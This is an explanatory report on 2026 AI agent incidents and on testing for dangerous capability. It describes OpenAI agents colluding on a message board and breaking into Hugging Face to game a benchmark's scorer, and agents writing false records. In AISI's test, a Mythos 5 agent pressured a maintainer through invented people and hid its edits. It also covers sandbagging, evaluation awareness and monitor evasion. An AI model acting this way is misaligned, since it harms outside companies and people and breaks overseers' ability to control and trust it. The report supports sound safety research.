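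OpenAI had been testing its models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw does not let anyone reach the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

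OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

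METR found that most of the agents joined the attack to learn how their tasks were scored, so that they could fool the scoring program. OpenAI (2026) had at first said that they wanted the solutions to the tasks. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But some of them had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version of the benchmark made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

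More than 90% of the agents already active on the message board joined the attack once it began. In their written reasoning, agents often described the attack as unethical or outside the task, and a few refused to take part for that reason. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. Some agents ended their own runs, giving up any chance of passing, so that the others could learn something about the scoring program from the result.

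About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. These records were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' reasoning showed that the records were meant for the scoring program. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to deceive people.

METR's counts of agents and messages are more reliable than its account of the agents' motives. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on other AI agents to analyse it. Those analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and METR could not rule out that their analysis was misleading. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered.

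### How OpenAI missed it

OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the attack, which OpenAI sets out in a technical report.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but they decide that the test can continue |
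| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI rebuilds the affected system, which erases the messages |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then shuts them out |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |

OpenAI therefore did not notice the agents' internet access until 11 days after they gained it and eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI already had monitors that check agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

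Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the attackers. The agents ran their own code on 41 of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data. They also used four accounts belonging to customers of other online services. By 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI locked away the research model and paused some of its training.

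This was a serious break-in, but the harm was limited. Booth points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm. New laws in California and New York require AI companies to report an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. The attack was well below that threshold, so OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose it.

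### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

AISI had its own incident in the same month, while comparing two simulated networks. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in total. The *Incident Report* describes 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of those runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
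| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions came from one long episode, in which an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also left accounts and instructions online, which later agents found and used, so the ten runs were not independent.

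The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI found no real-world harm. But it said that several cases came close to causing harm, and that preventing it depended on alert people because no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

AISI had made the behaviour easier by giving the agents internet access and turning off the developers' safety filters to see the most the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had also not told the agents what they must not do on the internet. But some agents went out of scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI does not know to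 what extent the agents believed the people they contacted were part of a fictional test.

### Other incidents

Several other cases came to light. In April Anthropic disclosed that a Mythos model in internal use had gained unauthorised access. The company found out when the model emailed a researcher. The day before OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, it revealed that it had shut down another internal system that had got out of its isolated environment.

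Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki in May, used it as a message board and imitated one of its administrators. The case became public in September. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that METR documented dozens more incidents in its Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

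### The case against the deployments

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind these incidents. People had built the agents to find security flaws, put them in flawed or permissive environments and set them hard or impossible tasks. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. She regards the behaviour as a form of reward hacking, an old problem in machine learning. She sees a more immediate danger in people deliberately giving capable agents the tools to do harm.

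Much of the evidence supports this view. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited systems used in nuclear plants, told Booth that isolated software environments are "notoriously insecure", and that OpenAI's was not truly sealed because it included a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants often have no physical connection to the internet. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that other critics of the industry also blame security lapses.

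OpenAI found that running the models with ChatGPT's software and instructions could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. The weights were the same, so a change in deployment was enough to prevent most of the behaviour. A hundredfold reduction still leaves some risk in a very large test. Applied evenly to the 700 attackers, it would have left seven, and a single agent started the message board. But most of the 700 joined because others had, so a much smaller group might never have formed.

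Mitchell's summary fits the AISI incident better than the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI asked its agents to hack, but it told them to attack one program through one flaw, and they knowingly broke that rule. Some of the earliest misconduct occurred during tasks that did not involve hacking. On 8 May, an agent that could not open the files it needed to fill in a spreadsheet tried and failed to break into an internal OpenAI system to get online.

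### The case against the models

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. He stresses that the agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised whenever those routes looked useful. Similar behaviour has appeared at several developers, which suggests it is not specific to one company's training. Hobbhahn told Stokel-Walker that AI companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to eliminate the behaviour but have not yet done so. He thinks the science is too immature to show whether it is inevitable.

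OpenAI's investigation supports the idea that training is part of the cause. In one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents increasingly probed parts of the system that were off limits, and training rewarded them for it. Agents also sent each other more unauthorised messages as training went on. OpenAI believes this began when agents it had taught to cooperate on shared tasks started cooperating where it had not allowed them to.

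Better isolation may not be enough if models keep this tendency. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of isolated environments before, and that the company could not patch everything "a creative AI can do". Hobbhahn asked what to expect from much more powerful models if developers cannot contain this one.

But the models differ more than Hobbhahn's argument suggests. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 went out of scope in about a fifth of its runs and five other models never did. Some of those five may have been less capable, so the comparison does not prove that their developers trained them better. OpenAI also discovered that it had been rewarding the behaviour, so it may be able to fix it. Its failure to remove the behaviour while accidentally rewarding it is weaker evidence of a deep problem than failure after a well-designed attempt would be.

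The two explanations are compatible. In the terms used for loss of control, Mitchell describes opportunity and Hobbhahn describes propensity, and the attack on Hugging Face needed both. Lax isolation let the agents reach another company, and training helps explain why so many of them tried.

### How cheating spreads between agents

The message board suggests that the influence of other agents is a third cause. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this influence, with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a faulty test. It could pass the test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report that the test was faulty.

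Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% did when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result. Cheating remained common even when the teammate's cheat was rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer caught all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who saw those cheats still cheated.

Tests on single agents can underestimate the risk from a group. If 16 agents work on the same problem and each has an independent 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or about 69%. If the system accepts the first cheat and all the other agents see it, most of them will probably cheat too.

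Vaid's results give some support to both readings. When the instructions told agents working alone that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated when they had no teammates' work to look at. Whoever writes the instructions chooses whether to include that sentence. Yet Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so at least one developer has trained a model that resists this kind of influence. Vaid cautions that the models' ranking may depend on the setting, because another study found that the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

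Honest agents could also slow the spread. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after a second warning. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite being warned.

The cheating in Vaid's experiments followed a pattern similar to the one at OpenAI, where an agent was hesitating to run code on Hugging Face's servers and another agent sent it a message telling it to go ahead. The hesitating agent treated the message as authorisation, although no person had given any. Cheating on a programming test is a much smaller offence than breaking into a company, however, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

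### Whether the agents escaped human control

The attack shows that agents can do unauthorised harm to outsiders while pursuing an assigned goal. It is much weaker evidence that they can stay beyond human control. The agents ran on computers that OpenAI paid for and could switch off, and neither OpenAI nor METR reports that they copied their own weights anywhere else. Early on 12 July a large share of them, including all 11 main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. The attack then lost most of its momentum. When Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day, some reported the problem on the message board and waited.

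More worryingly, OpenAI erased the first message board on 6 July, and agents had built another by 8 July. Agents near the end of their runs passed their notes to newer ones, so the group's projects continued after individual agents' runs ended. METR judged that together they reached several goals that no single agent of similar ability could have reached. The group may therefore cross the threshold for dangerous autonomy before any of its members would alone, which would make *D* lower than tests on single agents suggest.

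These agents were also not trying very hard to hide from people, so the incident does not show how well they could have hidden. Cotra, one of the investigators, emphasises this in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). In August 2026, she expected that frontier agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027. The attack felt to her more than halfway from the simple cheating of early 2026 to a full AI takeover.

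Her estimate of the distance from cheating to takeover is a personal impression, and it combines what agents can do with what they are inclined to do. The forecast about rogue deployments is more specific and more plausible. Models have improved since July, and GPT-6.2 Astra has solved a simulated network that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to solve in every attempt. The July incidents fit Kapoor and Narayanan's more hopeful hypothesis that small, visible failures will come first, though the agent in AISI's test tried to hide what it had done and failed only because a person was paying attention.

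The level of safeguards matters most for the capability window. GPT-5.6 Sol was doing useful work for customers under OpenAI's normal protections in the same month that it took part in the attack without them. With the weak safeguards of an internal test, the window had already closed for limited but real harm to other companies, though not visibly for lasting escape. With normal safeguards, it was still open for both as far as anyone knows, since AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

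### Evidence that would separate the two readings

An experiment could test the same model in different deployments, using a sealed copy of the internet with simulated companies and people. Researchers would give agents possible or impossible tasks, with or without clear rules about what is off limits, and with or without the usual safety filters. If agents broke the rules only when the task was impossible or the rules were unclear, Mitchell's reading would look right. If they also broke clear rules on tasks they could solve honestly, the models would be more to blame. The tasks should include ordinary office work, to show whether the behaviour depends on asking an agent to hack.

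The experiment would have to be large. If one agent in 1,000 went out of scope, there would be an 89% chance of seeing no cases in 122 runs, but a company running 30,000 agents could expect about 30. Some of the agents should be able to see one another's work, because Vaid's results suggest that how a model behaves alone is a poor guide to how it behaves in a group.

Researchers could also keep the deployment the same and vary the training. OpenAI says it now rewards models for stopping when a task is broken and for distrusting instructions from unauthorised agents. Hobbhahn's concern would weaken if models trained this way behaved well in situations the training had not covered, and if other developers got the same result. It would grow if the improvement appeared only in familiar situations, or if the models learned to hide misconduct from monitors.

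Details of past incidents would also help. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such cases systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, including the agents' "motives". METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators could study the second question by recreating the situation of 11 July in a sealed environment with copies of the research model, and varying what the model stood to gain and whom it would harm.

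## Whether tests can find the danger point in advance

Developers test new models before release partly to learn whether the models are near the dangerous end of the capability window. Until late 2025, testers could often rule out danger because models failed at tasks much easier than escaping or running AI research alone. Models now pass many of those tasks, so the evaluation organization METR relies more on trends and on what developers tell it.

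### How an inability argument works

An inability argument starts with a task that any agent capable of the harm could also do. If a model fails the task even when testers help it do its best, it can't do the harm either. For example, an agent that cannot keep a model running when one server breaks will not keep copies of itself running while investigators shut servers down.

A model that passes a test is not necessarily dangerous, because the harm may be much harder than the test task. Testers therefore cannot tell safe models from dangerous ones in the range of capability between the hardest test and the harm itself. Before its November update, METR's test suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. If danger begins at a horizon of one working month (167 hours), that range is 3.4 doublings wide, and models would take about a year to cross it at the current pace.

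The argument also assumes that a model failed because it lacked the ability. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and a model without it always fails the test. If the test misses the ability 10% of the time, the model's failure lowers the chance to about 2% (0.2 × 0.1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8)). If the test misses the ability 80% of the time, perhaps because the testers' software is poor or the model fails on purpose, the chance falls only to 17%.

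### METR's case in November 2025

In November 2025 METR used an inability argument to assess OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It considered two dangers: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and rogue replication, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown.

The model had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR then estimated that OpenAI's models could reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026 in the worst case. This was the 97.5th percentile of a projection that used the growth rates of OpenAI's past models and allowed for the company having had an equally capable model 60 days earlier. Most other ways of doing the calculation gave less than 20 hours, which METR considered too low for either danger.

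An agent with a 20-hour horizon would still fail at least half the time on longer tasks. For a tenfold speedup, people would have to stop checking most of the agents' code, because reviewing code often takes more than a tenth as long as writing it. Rogue replication would require agents to work reliably while fraud investigators and police looked for them. METR also expected agents to do worse in the real world than on its tasks, since agents that solved hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

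All of this depended on the 2 hours 42 minutes not being a serious underestimate, so METR checked several ways it could be wrong.

| Possible problem | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks are too easy | Combine the best result any agent achieved on each task | The suite could measure horizons up to about 10 hours |
| Some tasks are faulty | Leave out seven faulty tasks | Horizon rises to 3 hours 28 minutes |
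| Elicitation is weak | Try other scaffolding, including OpenAI's Codex | Codex does worse, with a horizon under an hour |
| Cheating hides real ability | Count cheating as success | Horizon rises to 3 hours 50 minutes |
| The model fails on purpose | Examine its reasoning in 81 transcripts | No sign of this |

The Codex result shows how much elicitation matters. A tester who had used only Codex would have underestimated the model by at least 1.4 doublings, or about five months of progress at the current pace, although the two sets of tasks were not identical. A larger token budget probably would not have helped much, because the model gained little after the first 5 million tokens of each attempt.

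The check for sandbagging, or deliberate failure, was weaker. METR used an AI monitor that had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging in an earlier test. It also relied on OpenAI's assurance, which it did not verify, that training had not directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR further argued that such an unreliable model could hardly mislead testers without leaving evidence, but this argument becomes less convincing as models improve.

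### Why the upper bound disappeared

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. It still sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended research task. But the tasks were not hard enough to set an upper limit on its ability. METR judged that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend and probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

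Later that month, METR (2026) had a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffolding. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended mainly on how METR counted such attempts.

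| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 2 hours 42 minutes | 11.3 hours |
| Discard the attempts | – | 71 hours |
| Count as success | 3 hours 50 minutes | More than 270 hours |

The choice of how to count cheating changed the older model's time horizon by half a doubling. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it changed the horizon by more than 4.5 doublings, or over 16 months of progress at the current pace. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left no data for several long tasks and produced a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend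 that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research.

An agent that cheats on a test by extracting hidden files uses some of the same skills it would need to break into a computer, so a low score may underestimate how dangerous the agent is.

The statistics have also become more fragile. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated time horizons more for recent models than for older ones, and the correction lowered some recent estimates by up to 20%. Kinniment and colleagues warned in the title of their November update that the capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

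By September, METR was using its own tests mainly to supplement other evidence. METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 primarily on known trends and on information from Anthropic, which provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made an employee available for interview. Three weeks later, METR (2026) ran five tasks on Claude Opus 5.5 over ten working days. It mainly asked whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic, which cannot be determined by testing a single model.

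METR (2026) found Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on work that a computer can check. METR thought the model was unlikely to be capable of fully automating AI research, but said it was uncertain. That is much less reassuring than its November 2025 verdict that the risk of AI takeover was very low if OpenAI's progress stayed on trend for the next six months.

### Models that recognise a test

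METR thought in 2025 that a model could easily tell when it was doing one of METR's tasks. Signs of this have since become more common. In the November system card (safety report) for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, OpenAI reported that Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and that, in some tests, it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). These results do not establish that the model hid any ability or behaved better because it recognised a test.

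Anthropic has tried to measure whether recognising a test affects what a model does. It uses tools that read a model's internal activity during tests of its behaviour, and an AI judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored that high, as did 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

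cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how recognition changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. This matters because the choice might have been trivial, or it might have been whether to break a rule. Researchers could find out by giving a model the same job in versions that look more and less like a test.

A model's ability to recognize when it is being tested is a more immediate problem for tests of propensity than for tests of capability. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would look safer than it is. To mislead testers about its capabilities, it would also have to fail convincingly at things it can do. If it failed only at the dangerous skills, its scores on ordinary work would stay on trend, and testers would have less reason for suspicion.

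A model can also confuse testers without sandbagging. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention that an obstacle, such as a missing file, had blocked their work. A tester who does not know about the missing file may conclude that the task was too hard.

### What can replace an upper bound

METR's 2025 forecast can be used to check how well trends substitute for tests. By METR's standard count, GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours in June were below the forecast's worst case for OpenAI in April. But an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours when METR tested it in March, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR had enlarged its suite in the meantime, so the new tasks may explain part of the difference. The forecast was therefore reasonable for OpenAI, the company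 it covered, but would have been a poor guide to a rival's model.

Trends are less useful for predicting a single dangerous skill. METR said it could not rule out a break in the trend, and even a steady average can hide a sudden jump in one skill. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's Zero Energy network, while GPT-6 Astra solved it every time.

Harder tasks can give an earlier warning if testers watch for the first partial successes. In 2025 METR gave versions of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two software projects that would take a person more than 20 hours. The agents failed all five attempts at each, but one attempt came notably closer than GPT-5 had to finishing a program that tells people when and where to stargaze. Five attempts are too few to show that an agent can't do a task, because an agent that succeeds 45% of the time would still fail five in a row about 5% of the time.

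Tests can give a warning only if someone decides beforehand which result would count as a warning. When Anthropic asked experts to use Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific problems, graders estimated that reproducing the experts' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report on the biology problem scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that these results did not cross Anthropic's next biology threshold but asks what score would have. Mowshowitz expects a sudden improvement at some point and doubts that this method will catch it in advance.

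OpenAI's thresholds have two levels, "High" and "Critical", so reaching High could at least serve as a warning. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that Astra reached High for AI self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol did not. Both models were already at Critical for cybersecurity.

Access to a company's data can reveal what tests miss, but companies limit what testers may publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's assessment. OpenAI had the legal right to block any of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on non-public information, although METR says its conclusions did not change during OpenAI's review. METR warned the public not to treat its assessment of the model as robust formal oversight.

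Reports of real misconduct avoid the problem of artificial tests. In June, METR argued that GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating was reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR also credited OpenAI with not training the model to hide its reasoning and with monitoring internal use extensively. The attack on Hugging Face began 15 days later. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, consistent with METR's argument, but OpenAI was not running its monitors on the tests involved.

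Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 records that the company raised its rating of alignment risk from very low to low after incident disclosures. Fewer incidents would be harder to interpret. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Investigators would need to examine the models' training to tell better behaviour from better concealment, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes this.

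Under the same proposal, the question is whether a developer's agents could cause serious harm without being caught. Answering it would come closer to measuring *D(S)*, the point at which an agent becomes dangerous despite the safeguards, than testing capability alone. METR has tried a small version, in which an agent pursued a side task during a software job while another model watched for it. The monitor's accuracy depended on how capable both models were, so developers would have to repeat the test whenever either one changed.

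### How the uncertainty compares with the window

GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours is 2.1 doublings short of a working month. The 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, even with cheating counted as failure, ran from 5 to 40 hours, a span of three doublings. If Astra's horizon is equally uncertain, with an error of 1.5 doublings in either direction, the true value could be anywhere from 14 to 113 hours. A window that closes at a working month would then have between 2 and 13 months left, with a central estimate of seven.

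The position of the dangerous end is even less certain. Moving it from 16 hours to a working year changes the answer by seven doublings, or 25 months. Longer tasks would help testers measure the models, but not determine which task length corresponds to serious harm.

Testers can compare models more accurately than they can measure any one model's capability. METR points out that the errors in its estimates are highly correlated across models, because they come largely from the choice of tasks, and every model gets the same ones. A developer can therefore have a fairly good idea of how fast its models are approaching the danger point without knowing how far away that point is.

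The uncertainty is smallest where testers can safely let a model demonstrate the dangerous ability. AISI knew GPT-6 Astra could break into a simulated company network because it watched the model do so, though this gave no advance warning. For automated AI research, company data should show the work speeding up somewhat before people become unnecessary, so developers will probably get a warning, perhaps of only a few months. Lasting escape is the hardest case because nobody has tested the whole process under realistic conditions, and an agent good at hiding from investigators might also be good at hiding its ability from testers.

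## What a narrow window means for deployment policy

Nobody knows how close today's agents are to the dangerous end of the window, but AI companies still have to decide whether to train, use and release each new model. The leading companies set capability thresholds in advance and plan stronger protections for models that reach them. If the window is narrow, a threshold low enough to give a useful warning also restricts a lot of useful work.

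### Tripwires and thresholds

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses "tripwire" to mean an ability dangerous enough to justify costly protections. A tripwire is the "if" part of an "if-then commitment". If a model has the ability, the developer will delay deployment or development until certain protections are in place. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure that consumers can't easily get that help before releasing it.

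Karnofsky wanted tripwires only for threats that are plausible, might arrive fairly soon and could do enormous damage, for example by creating a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion. A tripwire also makes sense only if the protections are hard to build, because a developer can adopt easy ones straight away. Fraud is a poor candidate, since banks would probably respond to the early cases before the losses became huge. Karnofsky's six candidates were mass persuasion, the automation of AI research, two abilities related to chemical and biological weapons, and two related to cyberattacks.

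Karnofsky paired each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that a developer could in principle run and use for key decisions. In biology, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to cause real harm, but no practical test could confirm that it was unable. Karnofsky therefore thought the developer should assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

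Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has two thresholds related to autonomy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework but was still using those thresholds in November.

| Threshold | What reaches it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | AI with wide access to sensitive assets and "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge" |
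| Anthropic, automated research | AI that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | AI that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help |
| OpenAI, Critical in AI self-improvement | AI that can fully automate AI research |

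Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Karnofsky quotes one from 2024, which covers a model that could help a non-expert develop known biological threats. In September 2025 the company extended its framework to cover models that might interfere with people's attempts to direct, change or shut them down.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends on both what the model can do and how much access people give it. The same model could be below the threshold in a chat window and above it when running the company's training systems. This is close to the idea behind *D(S)*.

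### Why replication is no longer a threshold

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The company later said it had wanted a threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. In October 2024 it decided that replication at the level it had first considered did not require the next set of safeguards. Replication became a "checkpoint" that would prompt more tests and faster preparation. It is not among the thresholds in the current version of the policy.

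Anthropic added a threshold for AI research at the same time, because AI that speeds up its own development could improve faster than people can evaluate it. OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, moving replication to a list of topics for further research and keeping AI self-improvement as a threshold.

The change makes sense if replication mainly makes other harms harder to stop. But both companies made the change before models could, from a single prompt, hack into a machine and copy themselves onto it. Neither company now has a separate threshold for that ability, although OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold covers some of the same skills.

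### How far below danger a threshold has to be

A model can become dangerous between two tests. If a developer tests every *t* months and the time horizon doubles every *T* months, the horizon grows between tests by a factor of

2^(*t* ÷ *T*)

With tests every six months, capability grows between tests by a factor of about 1.8 if it doubles every seven months, and about 3.2 if it doubles every 3.6 months. The threshold has to be below the danger point by at least that factor. Otherwise a model could pass one test and a successor could be dangerous before the next.

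Even this margin assumes that the developer responds instantly and measures perfectly. The table allows three months for installing safeguards, and then also allows for the measurement error of 1.5 doublings implied by METR's confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol. It uses the 3.6-month doubling time and assumes, for illustration, that danger begins at tasks that take a working month (167 hours).

| The margin covers | Doublings | Factor | Highest safe threshold |
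|---|---|---|---|
| Six months between tests | 1.7 | 3.2 | 53 hours |
| Also three months to install safeguards | 2.5 | 5.7 | 30 hours |
| Also measurement error | 4.0 | 16 | 10 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so it would already have exceeded the lowest of these thresholds. If agents become useful at one hour, the window is 7.4 doublings wide, and a four-doubling margin takes up more than half of it. If danger instead begins at 16 hours, the window is only four doublings wide and the margin takes up all of it, so the developer would need its stronger safeguards as soon as agents became useful.

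Monthly tests would help by reducing the full margin from a factor of 16 to about 6 and raising the threshold from 10 hours to 27. But testing more often can make the tests worse. Anthropic originally required a full assessment every three months, then extended the interval to six because teams were rushing evaluations instead of improving them. With a doubling time of seven months, the six-month interval allowed 0.86 doublings between tests. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a three-month interval would allow 0.83, so Anthropic would have to test twice as often to keep the margin it had.

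Anthropic used to aim for a sixfold safety buffer, measured in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. It admitted in 2024 that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and it dropped the number because the science of evaluation was not advanced enough to support it. The current policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

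All of these margins assume steady growth, so they would not have given warning of the sudden jump on AISI's Zero Energy network. When a skill can jump like this, a developer can act as soon as it can no longer rule out the danger. OpenAI did this in August, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Early tests had not shown that Astra was Critical, but OpenAI paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security rules. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

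### Testing before internal use

A test before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Anthropic's Risk Reports now cover some internal models, including any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

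Tighter security slows research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays" from the new security work, and many experiments stopped until staff could move them to safer systems.

Testing should not wait until release, even though there are serious objections to starting earlier. A model keeps changing while it trains, so a test at the start may reveal little about the model a month later. Testing also gives a dangerous model something to attack, and the July incident happened during a test. These are good reasons to secure the test environment first and to keep monitoring the model throughout training.

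### Release to vetted users

A developer can restrict its most capable model to people it trusts. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it limited access to selected organisations that maintain or defend important software, because the model was so good at finding security flaws. Its Fable models are available to the general public. Anthropic's biology safeguards use the same principle on a smaller scale, with filters that apply by default and exemptions for trusted users. In 2024, Anthropic published plans to judge applicants for such exemptions by how trustworthy they are and how beneficial their work is.

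Restricted release loses customers and keeps a useful tool from small organisations that may need it most. A hospital with one IT specialist is less likely to pass a vetting process than a large bank, and probably has weaker defences.

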